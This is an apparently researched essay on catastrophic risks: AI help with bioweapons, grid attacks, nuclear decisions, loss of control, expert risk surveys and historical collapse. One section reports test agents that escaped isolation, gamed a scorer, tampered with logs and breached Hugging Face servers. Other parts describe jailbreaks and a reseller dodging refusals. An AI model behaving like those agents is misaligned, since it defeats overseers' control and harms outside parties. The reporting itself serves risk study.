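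The result shows that a design tool can produce a working virus that does not exist in nature. It's weaker evidence that anyone could design a human pandemic. The researchers started from a very small, thoroughly studied virus, and about 19 in 20 designs still failed. They could find the working ones quickly because testing the designs on bacteria was safe and easy. No such test exists for human viruses, and no tool is known to predict how well a new one would spread.

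Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. But Brian Hie, who led the bacteriophage work, told The New York Times that newer versions of Evo can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, and that they might also produce new toxins. Specialised models can also be smaller and cheaper to run than leading chat models, so controls aimed only at the largest AI systems would not cover them.

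### What the developers say about their own models

AI companies now treat some of their models as potentially dangerous in biology. In July 2025 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating, the level at which a model might meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. The company called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly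 help well-resourced attackers.

In July, Anthropic also rated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it rated Mythos 5.1 the same way, "with some uncertainty", and gave direct access only to people and organisations it had vetted.

These are all self-assessments, in which each company writes its own thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides whether its product has passed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The earlier wording described help for teams with moderate resources and expert support, while the new wording requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold appears harder to meet. A model that falls short of it could still greatly help a capable team, which is what Anthropic says about Mythos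 5.

AI companies have a reason to understate the biological risk of their models, because a low risk rating makes a model easier to release, and a reason to overstate it, because a high rating makes the model look powerful. Outside trials would help to establish how large the risk is, but they take longer than companies take to release the next model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five real cases in which scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services used Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Three cases involved viruses, and two involved venoms and toxins. Most of the scientists had some connection with state institutions or funding.

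They received varying amounts of help. In one of the virus cases, filters kept the researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, and the weakest ones mainly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters mostly did not hinder the toxin research, because Anthropic had designed them to stop beginners from making known weapons of mass destruction.

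Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence that an attack helped by Claude is imminent. But Andrew Weber, a biosecurity specialist who reviewed the report before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The published details establish that some laboratories doing sensitive research want these models enough to get around the restrictions, but not that they are developing weapons for a state.

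Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

### How much more likely would an epidemic be?

The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In 2025 the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The table gives the specialists' median estimates.

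| Situation | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. If the rates stayed constant from 2026 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 20% at 0.3% a year, 67% at 1.5% a year, and 26% with safeguards.

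Most of the specialists expected AI to match the top virologists on the VCT only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the specialists' forecasts imply that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. But they probably treated a high score as a sign that AI could help people in the laboratory, and the trial has since found that it is a weaker sign of this than experts thought.

The specialists' answers are also somewhat inconsistent. They gave a slightly lower risk to a world in which half of all non-experts could make influenza virus than to one in which AI does well on a test, although the first sounds far more dangerous. They may have found it hard to imagine either world in detail, so the fivefold increase is better evidence that they think AI would raise the risk than of how much it would do so.

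GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by a different method. It combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate the risk of an epidemic started by one person acting alone. Suppose AI gave an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly risk might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra risk gives the average size of the epidemic assumed:

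12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths

That is about a tenth of the toll of COVID-19 in its first two years. The trial gives some reason to think that mid-2025 models increased ability by less than assumed, since the assumed 10 percentage points lies outside the range of −10 to +7. However, most of the participants had less education than GovAI's graduates, and they had only eight weeks to learn.

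### How far this is from a collapse

The forecasts give the chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which would be a disaster but is a much more common kind of event than a civilisational collapse. COVID-19 killed about 15 million people without causing a collapse, and the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 800 million deaths.

How often such an epidemic might grow into a catastrophe depends on the pattern that one assumes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's formula for terrorism, in which the chance of exceeding a death toll falls with its square root, implies that one in 89 human-caused epidemics above the lower threshold would also pass the higher one:

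√8,000 ≈ 89

At 1.5% a year, that comes to about a 1.2% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.25% at the baseline rate. If the chance of an epidemic fell with its size as steeply as Marani and colleagues found for natural epidemics, only about one in 590 would reach the higher threshold, and the chances would be about 0.2% and 0.04%. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody knows whether engineered epidemics would follow either pattern.

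The XPT's forecasts for engineered pathogens were 0.8% from superforecasters and 3% from biorisk experts. These presumably already include some of the risk added by AI, so multiplying them by five would count that part twice.

The calculation also assumes that AI changes only how often epidemics happen. If AI design tools let someone combine high lethality, wide spread and resistance to treatment, a larger share of epidemics would become catastrophes. That would increase the risk of collapse more than a larger number of unskilled attackers would, but it is the part of the risk with the least evidence for or against it.

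### Whether safeguards would work

Specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that two safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk due to AI. Companies would have to keep their most capable models private and protect them against "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also have to require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

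The world has adopted only part of this package. The United States has brought in new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. But some companies still release capable models for anyone to download, and users can cheaply strip out their safeguards. The developer can't take back such a model if a later trial shows that it is dangerous.

Developers of private models rely on several layers of protection, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains. They train a model to refuse some requests, use separate filters called classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers, and look for suspicious accounts. Each layer can fail, and one expert quoted by The New York Times compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". The novices in the Scale Labs study met refusals, but these did not seem to hinder them much.

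Strong safeguards on one company's model may only send people to another's. In one of Anthropic's cases, a service that resold access to Claude began passing the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Protection therefore depends partly on the least careful company with a capable enough model.

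Filters also hinder useful research. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its strongest publicly available model at the time, it admitted that harmless questions would sometimes trigger the safeguards. The same experiment can be a step towards a vaccine or a weapon, and a filter can't distinguish the two from the question alone. Anthropic therefore argues for trusted access, in which verified scientists get fuller use of a model. This would help legitimate laboratories, but it requires deciding whom to trust, and a scientist's good intentions may not be enough, since many scientists in the Soviet programme didn't know that they were working on weapons.

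### AI for defence

The AI abilities that cause concern also help people prevent and treat disease. In 2025, researchers at the University of Florida published an algorithm that predicts which coronavirus variant is likely to spread fastest. This could give vaccine makers an earlier start. The company Radical Numerics says its model can recognise both natural pathogens and ones designed with AI. AI might also help investigators trace an attack to its source, and the prospect of being caught could deter a government more than it would deter a lone attacker.

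In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its researchers are to use AI to develop medicines and vaccines, and to find ways to stop others from using it to make weapons.

Defenders should get more out of AI than a beginner with bad intentions, since they already have laboratories, trained staff and legal access to materials. But their job is harder, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to get a vaccine through trials, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people. AI can shorten vaccine design from months to days, but people would still have to do most of the work that follows.

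## Could AI cause a collapse by other routes?

Apart from helping people make biological weapons, AI could disable power and water systems, make a nuclear war more likely, or escape human control. Infrastructure failure and nuclear war could also happen without AI, and both would almost certainly leave survivors. Loss of control might kill everyone, but so far people have seen only its early steps. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, but their answers vary so widely that the median is a poor guide to the true risk.

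### Attacks on infrastructure

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists a crippling cyberattack on infrastructure among the main fears about AI. To cause a collapse, an attacker would have to break into power companies' computers, reach the machines that control the equipment, and cut off power in many places at once. The damage would have to outlast people's stocks of food, water and fuel. AI could help most with the work done on computers, because one person could run hundreds of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

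In December 2015, hackers working without AI opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers went to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. Software can also wreck machinery, as the Stuxnet worm did when it destroyed roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran, but its makers had designed it for that one plant. Causing lasting damage is the step most likely to fail in this route, because nobody has come close to using software to wreck the many large transformers, of different makes, whose loss could cause a months-long blackout.

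Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute measure hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. An AI system that takes over one can carry out many linked steps without help, but the designers of a range usually leave weaknesses for the attacker to find. A national grid combines old and new equipment owned by many companies, and its engineers can disconnect computers and operate the switches themselves. Success on a range is therefore weak evidence that AI can keep a country without power, though it is good evidence that AI can break into a poorly defended company.

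AI could also damage infrastructure by mistake. If many power companies used the same AI system to balance supply and demand, one fault could affect them all at once. Something similar happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most of the computers were working again within a week because technicians knew how to repair them. A fault in an AI system running the grid would be more dangerous if power companies no longer had staff who could run the grid without it.

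An AI system acting against people would have a reason not to attack the grid, because it would run in data centres that need electricity. A continent-wide blackout would probably shut it down too, unless it had first found another power supply.

### AI in military and nuclear decisions

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition between the United States and China over AI could make war more likely. One reason is that leaders have less time to decide in a crisis as armies automate, so they may rely on AI to judge whether an attack has begun, or even let it launch nuclear weapons.

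Several countries have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Automation might appeal most to a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike.

Even without the power to launch weapons, AI could contribute to a nuclear war if officers trusted a false warning from it. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. An AI system in his place might have done the same, or it might have given his superiors a confident analysis of an attack that wasn't happening. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks AI is poorly suited to judgements that depend on empathy and context. He argues that during the Cuban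 missile crisis, a system programmed to assume that both sides were rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy could also feed an AI system misleading information.

On the other hand, AI doesn't panic or get tired. It could help leaders avoid misreading each other and help inspectors check whether countries are keeping to arms control agreements. Whether it makes a crisis safer depends on how reliable it is in situations that have almost never happened, where its reliability is hardest to test.

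Fear of falling behind in AI could also lead a country to attack. It might believe that a rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down all its missiles. Doubting that it could retaliate in future, it might attack while it still could. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these efforts even if the AI were far more intelligent than people. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. Rendall and colleagues reply that states may be quick to fire in a crisis even if their fears are unfounded. A rival's AI capabilities are also harder to assess than its missile stockpile, so two countries could both go to war expecting to win.

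This case rests on reasoning about how states behave, not on any known crisis that AI made worse. Its weakest assumption is that leaders would delegate a launch decision or accept a machine's warning without checking it. There is no reliable estimate of how much AI raises the risk, but even a small effect could matter. Forecasts by nuclear experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute imply about a 17% chance by 2100 of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people. If AI raised the yearly risk by a fifth, that chance would rise to about 20%, and the increase would roughly cancel the benefit the experts expected from failsafe reviews.

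A nuclear war that AI helped to start would kill people the same way as any other, through explosions and then famine. AI makes such a war more likely but not much more severe.

### How people could lose control

For a loss of control to end in extinction, five things would have to happen:

- Developers build AI systems that outperform people at almost everything.
- The systems have aims that nobody intended, and nobody corrects them in time.
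- The systems get beyond the reach of anyone who could shut them down, for instance by copying themselves.
- They gain enough power over factories, energy and transport to manage without human help.
- They use that power in ways that leave nobody alive.

Moderate disagreements about each step produce huge disagreements about the result. If each has the same chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is:

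- one in three at each step: (1/3)^5 ≈ 0.4%
- one in two: 0.5^5 ≈ 3%
- 70%: 0.7^5 ≈ 17%

These totals happen to be close to the estimates of the XPT's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%), and to the average of about 18% in the latest survey of AI researchers, although that survey also counted outcomes short of extinction. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way. The calculation can also mislead, because a system clever enough to hide its aims would probably also be good at escaping, so the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

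Many accounts of how AI could become so capable depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies.

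Interest in the idea of an intelligence explosion now extends well beyond critics of the AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Some AI systems can already propose and test changes to themselves. But as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, such results don't show that progress would keep accelerating by itself. An explosion could stall for lack of computer chips, or because experiments take time no matter how clever the system designing them is.

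The step with the least evidence is AI managing without people. Today's systems depend on workers who build chips, repair power lines and run data centres. An AI system that killed those workers too early would not last long. David Krueger, who leads Evitable, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, describes a way round this obstacle in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). As AI automates more of the economy, he says, "we are handing over more and more power to it." On this view, companies would already have put AI in charge of the factories, so it might not have to seize them. That would take much longer than an escape from a data centre, giving people more chances to notice and change course.

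### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

The best evidence on the early steps comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI kept the agents apart, without internet access or any permitted way to communicate. The agents got round these restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models.

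OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's summary of the same name (2026), the agents found within four hours a way to cheat on any ExploitGym problem. They then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

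TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that by 10 July one agent had found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them with the others, and that another later combined them with software flaws to run its own code on several of the company's servers. The agents that joined the attack did so mainly to learn how the test worked and how to fool it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

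The intrusion is direct evidence that AI agents can get past the limits their developer sets, work together on a large scale and attack outsiders without being told to. The agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that there was too much material to read by hand, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hacks. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one.

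The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to beat a test, not to gain lasting power or harm people. A security specialist quoted by TechCentral.ie said the trouble began when researchers gave the agents about 200 impossible tasks. The agents also benefited from exposed login details, and gaining access to several servers is far from being able to run an economy. Still, an AI system could do serious harm while pursuing a trivial goal.

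Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more alarmed. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." That was her impression of how quickly things were changing, and nobody can measure how far away a takeover is. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring. Mother Jones also mentions many similar but smaller incidents.

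The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an expert panel that Bengio chairs, concluded that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that evading oversight may be one of the easier abilities to acquire. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

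### What surveys of AI experts find

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. In one question, it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The year before, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

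Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust. The question also covered outcomes other than extinction, so someone who expected people to survive under permanent AI rule could have given a high figure while thinking extinction unlikely.

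About 10% of the 19,874 invited researchers replied, and nobody knows whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed the question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

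Wording certainly affected another part of the survey. Researchers gave a median of 2042 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. Answers to a question about extinction could easily be as sensitive to wording.

Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began, probably partly because worried people chose to attend. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the question to 241 AI models. Their answer of 10% matches AI Impacts' median but is not independent support for it, because the models probably learned from published surveys.

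*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates for the next few years. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts estimated the risks in their own fields over three rounds, saw each other's reasons and could change their minds. The table shows their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies take no further precautions against AI risks, then if they take practical, cost-effective ones.

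| Source of risk | No further precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with unintended aims | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are far higher than the XPT's because the threshold was far lower. Saeri and colleagues set it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. The XPT's threshold was 800 million deaths, and its AI experts gave AI a 0.35% chance of reaching it by 2030.

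The two results may be less inconsistent than they look. If the chance of a disaster falls with the square root of its death toll, as in the formula for terrorism that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used, then one in 28 disasters that kill a million people would kill 800 million:

21.5% / √800 ≈ 0.8%

That is about twice the XPT experts' figure, and the remaining gap would shrink if many of the panel were thinking of financial losses. The categories also overlap, so adding them would count some disasters more than once. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes biological and nuclear weapons, so its 21% is not an estimate for attacks on infrastructure alone.

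### The estimates in the headlines

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Newspapers then collected what people in the field call "p(doom)", their personal probability of an AI disaster. The table combines figures from Axios, SMARTmania and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

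| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom", no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | About 20% | "Doom", no date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome, no date |
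| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Doom", no date |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, no date |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | No number | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

The figures can't be averaged, because "doom" means extinction to some people and the end of civilisation or of human control to others. These people also aren't a fair sample. Irving's and Nanda's estimates come from interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that approached people through its own contacts and says its sample isn't representative.

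LeCun rated war a greater risk than AI, as the XPT's superforecasters did for catastrophe but not for extinction. He didn't define the "nuclear Holocaust" in his comparison or say how likely it was, so his view is compatible with a wide range of odds for AI. He thinks any number is a wild guess. Hinton agrees, despite his much higher estimate, and told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling." In the same month he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

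### What the sceptics dispute

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she compares predictions that can't be disproved to religious arguments. Nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction, but researchers can test the steps that lead to it, such as whether AI agents evade monitoring or resist being shut down. Scientists study nuclear winter similarly, by examining fires, smoke and crops separately. Khlaaf's objection is strongest against precise numbers and against scenarios that leave out these steps.

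Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could turn a deadly design into a weapon. He says the physical work depends on conditions such as temperature and on the order of steps, and one mistake can ruin it. He adds that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI system could trick people into doing the work, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it could use an automated laboratory instead.

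Both replies assume a system much more capable than any that exists, so they don't refute Xing's point as it applies today. But his point is based on what human scientists find hard, so it is a weaker guide to what a far more capable system could do. The two sides disagree more about whether such a system is coming than about laboratory work.

Other critics quoted by Scientific American say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be a good reason to spend money and attention differently, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

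### Why AI ranks higher for extinction than for near-term harm

The XPT's forecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but more likely to cause extinction by 2100. One likely reason is that an AI system that nobody could stop might keep harming survivors. Another is that nuclear weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people are ready to launch now, while AI systems that could take control from humanity don't exist yet.

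In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think AI is much more likely to spread false information than to cause extinction and still consider it the most likely cause of extinction.

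The long-term risks from AI may be closer than they once seemed. In 2016, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, they expected this by 2042. If they are right, such systems will exist for 58 of the 74 years between 2026 and 2100.

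## Can a collapse be put down to one cause?

Few collapses have had a single cause. Historians usually find several that made each other worse. The four threats compared here can also worsen each other. For example, war can cut off fuel, and a fuel shortage can start a war. When several threats contribute to one disaster, their shares of the blame can add up to more than 100%. Separate estimates for each threat are still useful because they are easier to check and show who could prevent each one.

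### What brought down past states

Luke Kemp, an affiliate of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), has compared hundreds of past states, 324 according to the Irish Times (2025). In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years and that of an empire larger than a million square kilometres at 155. Most states ended without a societal collapse.

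*Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Kemp's research suggests collapse rarely has one cause. Political instability, environmental damage, inequality and technological change reinforce each other until a society can no longer absorb a shock. Jehn (2025), one of Kemp's co-authors, describes the process in four steps in a sympathetic review, *The people's history of collapse*. Rulers build institutions that extract wealth from everyone else, inequality grows, corruption and rivalry among the elite weaken the state, and then a shock brings it down. In Jehn's view, it hardly matters whether the shock is a drought, a war or something else.

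Kemp's account of Rome begins with conquest, as Tainter's does. Plunder kept taxes low and allowed the state to tolerate corruption, although most of the gains went to the elite. Later, Rome's neighbours were either too poor to be worth conquering or, like the Sasanian Empire in Persia, too strong. The plunder stopped, but the elite kept enriching itself, so most people became poorer and the elite split into factions. The weakened western empire could not withstand outside attack. Rome was also getting less energy back for the energy it put in, but Jehn writes that this alone rarely causes a collapse.

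The historian Kyle Harper gives much more weight to nature, arguing in *The Fate of Rome* (2017) that climate change and disease did much to bring the empire down. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* lists the shocks he identified, including an epidemic, possibly smallpox, that began in 165 and killed perhaps 10–20% of the empire's people, and another that began in 249. In *Climate change, society, and pandemic disease in Roman Italy*, Zonneveld, Harper and colleagues (2024) used marine sediment to reconstruct temperature and rainfall at intervals of about three years, and found that cold periods coincided with major outbreaks.

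Disease can't explain by itself why the western empire fell when it did. The first of these epidemics began three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne in 476, and the plague of Justinian began 65 years after. Disease may have weakened the empire and later helped to prevent the reconquest of the west. Harper also treats disease as partly man-made. He told Gizmodo, in *What Ancient Rome Can Teach Us About Climate Disasters*, that the Romans had built a more interconnected world, and that the spread of civilisation has increased the threat of pandemics.

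In a video for the World Economic Forum's *Why do civilizations collapse?* (2016), the historian Ian Morris names five factors that were almost always present in collapses: uncontrollable migration, new epidemics, failing states and the wars that follow, broken trade routes that lead to famine, and climate change. Some of these could be results as well as causes. A failing state is nearly the definition of a collapse, and people migrate from places that are collapsing, so finding all five together doesn't show which came first.

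### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers divide a risk into three parts. The hazard is what strikes, exposure is who or what is in its way, and vulnerability is how badly they cope. In the Texas blackout of 2021, the hazard was the cold, the people who relied on the state's grid were exposed, and poorly protected gas wells and power stations made them vulnerable. El Paso had few power cuts in the same cold spell. It is on a different grid, and its electricity company had prepared its power stations for the cold after an earlier freeze.

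In the simplest case, the expected harm is the three parts multiplied together. Suppose a blackout has a 1% chance of happening each year, would affect 100 million people, and would kill 2% of them:

0.01 × 100,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 expected deaths a year

Halving any of the three numbers halves the deaths, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real cause. One may still be much easier to reduce than the others.

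| Threat | Hazard | What raises exposure | What raises vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biology | Release of an engineered pathogen | Air travel, crowded cities | Lack of immunity, vaccines and hospital beds |
| AI | Misuse, failure or loss of control | Letting AI run grids, factories or weapons | Having no staff who can do the work without it |
| Energy shortage | Loss of fuel or electricity | Reliance on one grid or shipping route | Small fuel stocks, few spare transformers |
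| War | Attack, and soot from burning cities | Living near a target; for nuclear winter, living almost anywhere | Dependence on imported food |

The same threat can be a hazard in one disaster and a source of vulnerability in another. A fuel shortage that people could survive in a normal year might be deadly during an epidemic, when hospitals need electricity and ambulances need diesel. AI could increase the biological hazard by helping an attacker make a pathogen, and could reduce vulnerability to it by helping defenders develop a vaccine.

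Differences in vulnerability also make past collapses a poor guide to the death toll of a modern one. Kemp argues that many collapses benefited ordinary people, because the states they lost had mostly taxed, conscripted or enslaved them. His modern example is Somalia, where infant mortality was 24% lower a decade after the government fell in 1991, but Somalis could still trade with countries that had not collapsed. People also seem to have grown taller after the western Roman empire fell, but a reader's comment on Jehn's review cites research that attributes this to less disease in a sparser population, and finds that diets had been better under the empire. Kemp himself expects future collapses to be far worse than past ones.

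### How one threat can lead to another

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor after the American oil embargo is a well-known case of an energy shortage leading to war. Food shortages may have similar effects. *Droughts and conflicts during the late Roman period* finds that severe droughts probably contributed to the "Barbarian Conspiracy" of 367, a damaging series of attacks on Roman Britain. Across the western empire, unusually warm and dry summers often came before military conflict. But in the east, the summers before conflicts were often unusually wet, so the link between drought and war doesn't hold for the whole empire.

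War can also cause an energy shortage, as the fighting in the Persian Gulf did in 2026. This could create a loop in which countries that lose their fuel supply in one war start another to get it back, but in 2026 importers mostly rationed fuel and used their stocks.

War gives governments a reason to develop biological weapons as well. During the First World War, German agents infected horses and mules intended for the Allied armies. During the Second World War, Britain tested anthrax on a Scottish island and made 5 million contaminated cattle cakes in case it needed to retaliate against Germany, which had no comparable programme. Britain never used them, so an incentive to build such a weapon doesn't always lead to an attack. War can also spread disease unintentionally, as when crowded army camps and troopships spread influenza in 1918.

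The link from AI to biological attacks has the least direct evidence, since the one sizeable laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices.

Some links make later disasters less likely or less severe. The oil shock of 2026 pushed drivers towards electric cars, which should make the next oil shock less harmful. Systems researchers call this a stabilising feedback. In a destabilising feedback, each failure causes more failures of the same kind. North Korea's power cuts, for example, stopped the electric trains that carried coal to its power stations. Anyone who counts only the destabilising links will overestimate the danger.

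### Why shares of the blame can exceed 100%

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major war by some date. The chance of an engineered pathogen causing a catastrophe is 3% if the war happens and 1% if it doesn't. The total risk is:

0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.2%

Without any chance of war, the risk would be 1.0%. War therefore accounts for 0.2 percentage points out of 1.2, or about 17%.

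Suppose the 3% and the 1% are both twice as high as they would be without AI. Removing AI would halve the total risk to 0.6%, so AI accounts for 50% of the risk. Removing engineered pathogens would eliminate the risk, so biology accounts for 100% of it.

| Cause removed | Risk that remains | Share due to that cause |
|---|---|---|
| War | 1.0% | 17% |
| AI | 0.6% | 50% |
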